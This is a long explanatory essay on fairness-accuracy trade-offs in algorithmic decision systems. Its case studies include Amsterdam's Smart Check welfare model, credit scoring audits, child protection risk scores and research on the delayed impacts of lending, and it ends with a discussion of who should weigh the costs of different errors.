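*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) applied a similar idea of fairness to tax audits, with a different result. It examines how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could choose whom to audit without auditing people on lower incomes more often than richer people. More flexible models were more accurate but concentrated audits further on people with low to middle incomes. Standard fairness methods, which were designed to treat similar people in different groups alike, came at a "steep cost to revenue". Directly limiting how audits were distributed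 by income had only a modest cost. Much of the steep cost therefore came from using methods designed for a different kind of fairness. The choice of accuracy as a measure also matters, because an audit that recovers $50 counts as much towards accuracy as one that recovers $50,000, despite bringing in far less revenue.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted the model to replace the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

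The city gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also dropped postcodes because they could stand in for ethnicity.

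The table gives results for the original model from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
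| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also more practical, because the city can calculate it by checking only the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the others were not worth investigating.

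Even if false positives made up the same share of each group, innocent non-Dutch applicants would be more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the false positive rate, which counts only innocent people, would be about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones.

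### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

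To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among people who had been worth investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among people who had not been worth investigating. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in how often they were wrongly flagged, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Parents also became even more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged. The impossibility theorems rule out only exact equality, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such side effects mathematically guaranteed.

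*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, records what the city expected before the live pilot. The city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

Neither held in the pilot, which ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the register. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to be worth investigating than those flagged under the old process. In November 2023 the city announced that it would drop the project.

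Amsterdam's pilot cannot show that fairness makes a model worse, though it is sometimes taken as proof. The city did not run the original model alongside the reweighted one, so nobody knows whether the original would have done better on the same applications. The model also replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so there was no current record of their decisions to compare with the model's.

The threshold probably explains much of the poor performance. The city flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, and the two sets are otherwise alike, an application that scores 0.56 has about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations,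 but it would not necessarily have corrected the reversed bias, which Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain.

The city's advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project, arguing in 2022 that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalising error rates would not have resolved that objection, because every applicant would still have been screened.

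### Credit scoring in Europe

Lenders can measure the cost of a fairer model directly in profit, but many studies report AUC, which measures how well scores rank people. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe; 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The ratio in the table is the approval rate for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group divided by the rate for other applicants, so 1 means equal rates.

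| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains one model to predict default and a second to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. It penalises the first model when the second succeeds. Its AUC is 2.7 points lower than the neural network's, a loss of nearly half the network's advantage over logistic regression. It is still more accurate than logistic regression, and fairer. A bank that uses logistic regression could therefore improve both accuracy and fairness by switching, while a bank that already uses the neural network would lose some accuracy. Reweighting the training data brought the ratio to 0.85 and lost 1.1 points of AUC.

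Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. The results support this for ranking, but a lender also needs accurate probabilities to set interest rates. The logistic regression ranked applicants usefully, but its Brier score was 0.162, where lower is better. Giving every applicant a 15.2% risk would score better, about 0.129, if the test data had that default rate. Comparing AUCs would not show how mitigation affected the model's probabilities.

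The loss can look much larger when it is measured in profit. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) compares fairness methods on seven credit datasets, using equalized odds as the criterion. Bringing the difference in error rates below 0.2 reduced profit by 4.91% on average, or less than one cent per euro lent. Eliminating the difference cost more than 35% of profit. This pattern fits the theory that the first steps towards parity cause the smallest losses. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because the researchers used the same test data to choose the best combinations of profit and fairness and to report their results.

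A lender can lose a third of its profit without losing much accuracy. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a bank and it lends to 1,000 of them. It earns €1,000 on each of the 900 loans that are repaid and loses €5,000 on each of the 100 that are not, so its profit is €400,000. If a fairness constraint makes the bank replace 20 borrowers who would repay with 20 who default, it makes 40 more errors, and its accuracy falls by two percentage points. Its profit falls by 30%, to €280,000. Profit falls so much more because it is the small difference between two large sums, and a few more bad loans can remove much of it.

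### When ignoring race makes a lender's model less accurate

A lender can also find that a more accurate model is fairer under one idea of fairness but not under another. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. The platform's model did not use race or gender. For the audit, the platform estimated both from other information, such as borrowers' names.

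The study compared how profitable the loans were. If a lender sets interest rates to match each borrower's risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men had therefore received cheap loans, and women expensive ones.

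The researchers considered two other explanations. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskier groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them. Some groups might be better at shopping around for cheap offers, but the same gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted their first offer.

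The researchers could not see the platform's own risk scores, so they trained a similar model on the same features. It underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors but raised AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference within the margin of error. As with the Southern European lender, a problem that affected what people paid had little effect on AUC.

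| Effect of adding race and gender | Black applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | −3 points | −0.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Change in average interest rate | +0.8 points | +0.3 points | Almost none |

The corrected model is fairer if judged by calibration by group, but less fair to Black applicants if judged by equal approval rates. They would get fewer and more expensive loans. The model would also be illegal in the United States. Lenders can look for other features that would correct the scores, but Coots and colleagues note that it is unclear which would work here.

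The audit covers one lender, and the researchers' model only approximates the platform's. However, they also found supporting evidence in the platform's actual prices. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. The finding about Black borrowers contradicts the common expectation that a biased model overstates a disadvantaged group's risk. A constraint that raised Black borrowers' approval rate would make this model less well calibrated, whereas better calibration for women would also mean approving more of them.

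## From accurate predictions to good decisions

Organisations usually want accurate predictions as a means to some other result. A child protection agency wants fewer injured children, and a lender wants borrowers who repay. When a fairness requirement makes a model less accurate, the loss of accuracy matters to the organisation only if its decisions also get worse.

Many discussions assume that accurate predictions lead to good decisions. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Sina Fazelpour describes the common view that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in a model mirrors a conflict between those values in society. On this view, engineers should draw the fairness-accuracy frontier, and officials, philosophers or the public should choose a point on it. This division of work makes sense if the model alone makes the decision, the recorded outcome is the right one to predict and the decision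 has no later effects, because every wrong prediction is then a wrong decision.

Fazelpour gives three reasons why these conditions often fail. The recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the decision is about, as when a hospital tool predicted spending instead of illness. The model may only advise human decision-makers, who have other information. And decisions made now may change the people who apply later. In such cases, he argues, a less accurate model can lead to decisions that are both fairer and more accurate. He claims that a frontier drawn for the model alone may misidentify where values conflict, not that such conflicts disappear.

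### When people use the score

Suppose caseworkers review 100 reports about children. In 80 of them the caller's account matters most, and in the other 20 the family's history does. The caseworkers rely on their own judgement for the 80 and on a model for the 20.

| | 80 reports where the call matters most | 20 reports where history matters most | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 95% | 50% | 86% |
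| Model 1 alone | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Model 2 alone | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| Caseworkers with model 1 | 95% | 50% | 86% |
| Caseworkers with model 2 | 95% | 90% | 94% |

Model 2 is 8 points less accurate than model 1, but the agency's decisions are 8 points more accurate with it. The agency gets this gain only if caseworkers know when to rely on the model. The fairness of decisions can also differ from the fairness of the model. Amsterdam's caseworkers and its original welfare model had opposite biases, which might have partly cancelled out if the city had combined the caseworkers' judgments with the model's predictions.

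Some of the best evidence on how people use scores comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in one US county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate and investigate roughly 30% of them. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years.

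Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams could see their family's score, although the agency carried out no more investigations. The teams did not achieve this by following the scores, since they were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have used other grounds to make better choices about whom to investigate, because investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped teams pay more attention to recent changes in a family.

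If that is right, the model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helped. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any score, even an inaccurate one, would have helped by reminding teams to think about family history. They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They say in their abstract that people and the algorithm together would do better than this, but when they assumed realistic effects of an investigation, the difference in children's health was within the margin of error, even though the assumptions favoured the algorithm. There is firmer evidence that following the scores alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than social workers did without the tool. Results for Black children are much less certain, because the trial included only about 170 of them.

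*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. Researchers transcribed discussions of 207 reports, some of them by teams that could see the score. Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one of them called "useless". They usually explained away scores that contradicted their view. One team, for example, decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19, because the agency had already looked into the problems that seemed to have raised the score.

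Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall. The tool may still have been useful, since decisions also barely varied with scores in the trial where injuries fell. Douglas County told its teams to open the score only after their initial discussion, so it had little chance to affect what they talked about. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

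If staff ignore middling scores, a fairness adjustment that moves a family's score from 9 to 12 may lower the model's measured accuracy without changing who gets investigated or making the decisions any fairer.

Staff elsewhere have responded more directly to risk scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though these are a less direct measure of harm than injuries. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

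In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and co-authors found that a screening tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. Across 121 counties in eight states, Eiermann (2024) found that adopting risk scores reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment by about 1% among investigated children. The reductions were concentrated among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Broadly similar risk scores have thus had quite different effects on decisions, and an agency could not have predicted these effects from the models' accuracy.

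### Risk and benefit

Even if staff follow a score exactly, the people at highest risk are not always the ones an agency can help most. Suppose the agency has time to visit only one of two children.

| | Risk of serious harm without a visit | Risk with a visit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Child B | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

A programme that ranks children by risk will visit child A, which gives the higher expected precision (60% against 30%). But the expected number of children harmed is then 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85, compared with 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 if it visits child B.

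If the two children belong to different groups, a fairness rule might move the visit from A to B. This would lower precision by the same amount whichever child the visit helps more. But it would reduce harm if the visit helps B more, as in this example, and increase harm if it helps A more.

This may partly explain why social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Within the past year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so another visit might have achieved little. The researchers think the teams may have weighed the likely benefit of a visit as well as the risk.

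Benefit is harder to predict than risk, because nobody can observe what happens to the same child both with and without a visit. To estimate benefit, an agency needs a randomised trial or a convincing comparison between similar families. The difference between risk and benefit matters more for some decisions than for others. Detention prevents most crimes outside jail, so a defendant's risk is a fair guide to how much crime detention would prevent, but a much worse guide to who would benefit from counselling.

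### When decisions change later scores

A loan can raise a borrower's credit score or lower it, depending on whether the borrower repays. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses this effect to work out when a fairness requirement helps the group it is meant to protect.

In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A refusal leaves it unchanged. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change for someone who gets a loan is

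75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive when p is above two-thirds. The bank is more cautious. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, lending is profitable only when p is above 80%. A profit-seeking bank will therefore refuse some people whose scores would probably have risen.

Take an invented group of 300 applicants, with 100 at each of three levels of risk.

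| Who gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| Only the 100 people with a 90% chance of repaying | +17.5 |
| Also the 100 with a 70% chance | +20 |
| Also the 100 with a 30% chance | −7.5 |

The bank would choose the first row. A fairness requirement that makes it lend to two-thirds of the group raises the group's average score further, but one that makes it lend to everyone lowers the average. Liu and colleagues call the relationship between a group's lending rate and its average change in score the outcome curve. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, so a fairness requirement can help the group by moving the bank towards the peak, or harm it by pushing the bank too far past the peak.

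Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, but not when it cost ten times that profit. At the higher loss, the bank lends to fewer people in either group, so matching the two groups' lending rates requires fewer risky loans. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case, but they show that neither criterion is always safer. They also show that fairness requirements are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.

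They suggest instead raising the disadvantaged group's average credit score as much as possible while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers. It also treats the credit score as the measure of how well people are doing, although a loan for urgent medical care may be worth a lower score.

The lender may gain later as well. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulated lending with credit scores from the same source and assumed that refusals lower scores too. One version of fairness aimed to reduce the refusal rate of whichever group was refused at a higher rate. Lowering the score required of Black applicants from about 655 to 580, with no change for white applicants, led to fewer refusals. The lender also did better in the next round than if it had ignored fairness, because borrowers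 who had repaid their first loan were now safer customers.

A second version aimed for equal refusal rates, which the lender could reach partly by refusing more white applicants. In this version, the lender's later results were best when it gave fairness no weight. Both comparisons cover only the next round and leave out what the lender lost in the first round, so they do not show that the lender would gain overall.

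In the same study, a lender's accuracy rose because its customers had become worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues considered an extreme case in which repaying never raises a score and defaulting lowers it by 150. Giving fairness a small weight led the lender to approve more Black applicants who were likely to default. Their scores fell, and so did their chances of repaying a future loan. The lender could then correctly refuse more of them, which raised its accuracy. A measure based on the lender's profit and losses from loans did not improve.

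An organisation may also accept worse predictions for a while to learn more. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2020) uses recruitment data from a large US company to compare ways of choosing applicants for interview. A standard model favours the kinds of people the company already knows a lot about. The paper's alternative raises an applicant's score when their chance of success is more uncertain. If one applicant almost certainly has a 20% chance of success, and another's chance is probably 15% but could be 30%, this model may choose the second. The company then learns something whether or not that applicant succeeds.

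This approach selected a more diverse group than the company's existing practice, and more of the people it chose were hired. The standard model also improved the hiring rate, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Being hired is only a rough sign of quality, since it reflects the company's judgement, not how well people did the job.

Fazelpour gives another example from research on teams. Making a very homogeneous team slightly more diverse can harm its performance at first, whereas making an already mixed team more diverse can improve its performance. An employer that stopped after the first step might conclude that diversity and performance conflict. A model that scores each applicant separately would not capture how diversity affects the team.

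### Are unequal error rates unjust in themselves?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think agencies should judge policies by their consequences. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then usually applying one threshold to everyone. Accurate estimates can mean using group membership, such as gender. Men are usually more likely than women with similar criminal records to commit a violent crime later, so a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk and lead judges to treat them too harshly. Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for this reason.

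They oppose equalising error rates because, when the distribution of risk differs between groups, it often requires treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk, which can harm members of every group. They accept exceptions where a decision has wider effects, but would justify these policies by those effects, not by a formula for equal errors. For example, different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body might benefit all students.

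Error rates also depend on who is in the data. Suppose 100 defendants from one group would not reoffend and a court detains 40 of them, a false positive rate of 40%. If the police then needlessly arrest another 100 people from that group who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 20%. The court looks fairer to the group by this measure, although it still detains the same 40 people and the police have treated the group worse.

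Someone could accept all this and still consider unequal error rates an injustice. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, a court using the single threshold in Broward County would have detained Black defendants more than twice as often as white defendants. A rule that minimises total harm counts each of these detentions equally, however they are distributed between the groups. If past discrimination helps explain why one group has a higher measured risk, detaining more of its members who would not have committed a violent crime adds to the harm that discrimination has already done.

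The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) draws on her work, including her distinction between what one ought to believe and what one ought to do. A correct estimate of a defendant's risk concerns what the court ought to believe, but it doesn't settle whether the court should detain that person.

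This is a good reason to care about who bears the errors. It is a weaker reason to make error rates equal, because a court could do that by detaining more innocent white defendants, which would not help any Black defendant. Someone who judges policies by their consequences can also care about who bears the errors, by giving extra weight to harm to people who are already disadvantaged.

Cooper and Abrams argue more broadly that research on the trade-off relies on moral assumptions that researchers rarely state. They point out that papers often discuss the "cost of fairness" but seldom the cost of accuracy, so fairness is always what has to be justified. They also object to defining fairness as equality between groups, since affirmative action, for example, treats people differently to make up for past disadvantage.

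Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Setting the problem up as optimisation does not force fairness and accuracy to conflict, since the calculation can show that no accuracy is lost. Cooper and Abrams also say that, as far as they know, nobody had tried to model past unfairness in the records and remove it, but Blum and Stangl had done much of this in 2019. But Cooper and Abrams are right that many studies look only at immediate effects. For instance, a bail study that counts only crimes prevented during detention will miss any later arrests that detention helps to cause.

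Cooper and Abrams are also right that collecting better data can harm people. Researchers often suggest collecting more information about the group for whom a model works worst, to improve fairness without losing accuracy. They point out that this can mean more surveillance of people whom governments already watch closely. The burden also varies between individuals. Most people lose nothing by answering a question about gender identity, but answering may expose a transgender person to discrimination.

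### Who should set the prices?

Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is and how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A developer can estimate how many more cases a programme would miss under a fairness requirement, but has no special authority to say whether that is acceptable. The agency using the model has more authority, and may have its own interests. For example, the public may blame a judge when a released defendant commits a crime, but few people hear about someone detained needlessly, so a court may have a reason to favour detention.

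People affected by the decisions often know things that officials don't, such as how much a needless investigation harms a family. But they don't all want the same thing, since potential victims and innocent defendants face different risks. Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is therefore a political choice, and there is a good case for having an accountable public body make it openly, after hearing from both groups. Fazelpour's argument implies that this body should not wait for engineers to present a finished set of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, because by then someone has already chosen which outcome to predict and perhaps how staff will use the score.

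Surveys can show what the public would prefer. Bosri and colleagues recruited 777 US participants online in 2025 and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of decision. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a person or an automated system to assess the risk involved. Some then chose between fairness and accuracy in a task that used favouritism towards brunettes to represent bias.

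| Decision | Chose accuracy over fairness | Found human assessment acceptable | Found automated assessment acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 80% | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 78% | 49% | 48% |
| Mortgage | 75% | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Job application | 68% | 75.8% | 44.3% |

In the prison scenario, 45% of participants chose the most accurate system even though it strongly favoured brunettes, and another 35% accepted moderate favouritism. Earlier studies that Bosri and colleagues review also found that people tend to put accuracy first, especially in medicine.

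These figures are weaker evidence about real discrimination than they seem. Brunettes are not a disadvantaged group, and participants might have answered differently about race. Participants also had to choose between a strongly biased system and one that gave "highly incorrect" results, whereas the accuracy lost in real programmes is often a few percentage points or less. They did value fairness. When the alternative was protecting the privacy of people in the training data, 63% in the prison scenario and 76% in the job scenario chose fairness.

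Participants preferred human assessment in every scenario except insurance, where the difference was not significant. Many said a person can take account of circumstances missing from the data, such as how someone got into debt or how they have changed since. They also worried that people are prejudiced and inconsistent. Participants from minority groups were less willing than others to accept automated assessment in prison sentencing (p = 0.045), but this was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. A larger survey of people who have been through these systems, as defendants or victims, would be more useful to a court than another survey of the general public.
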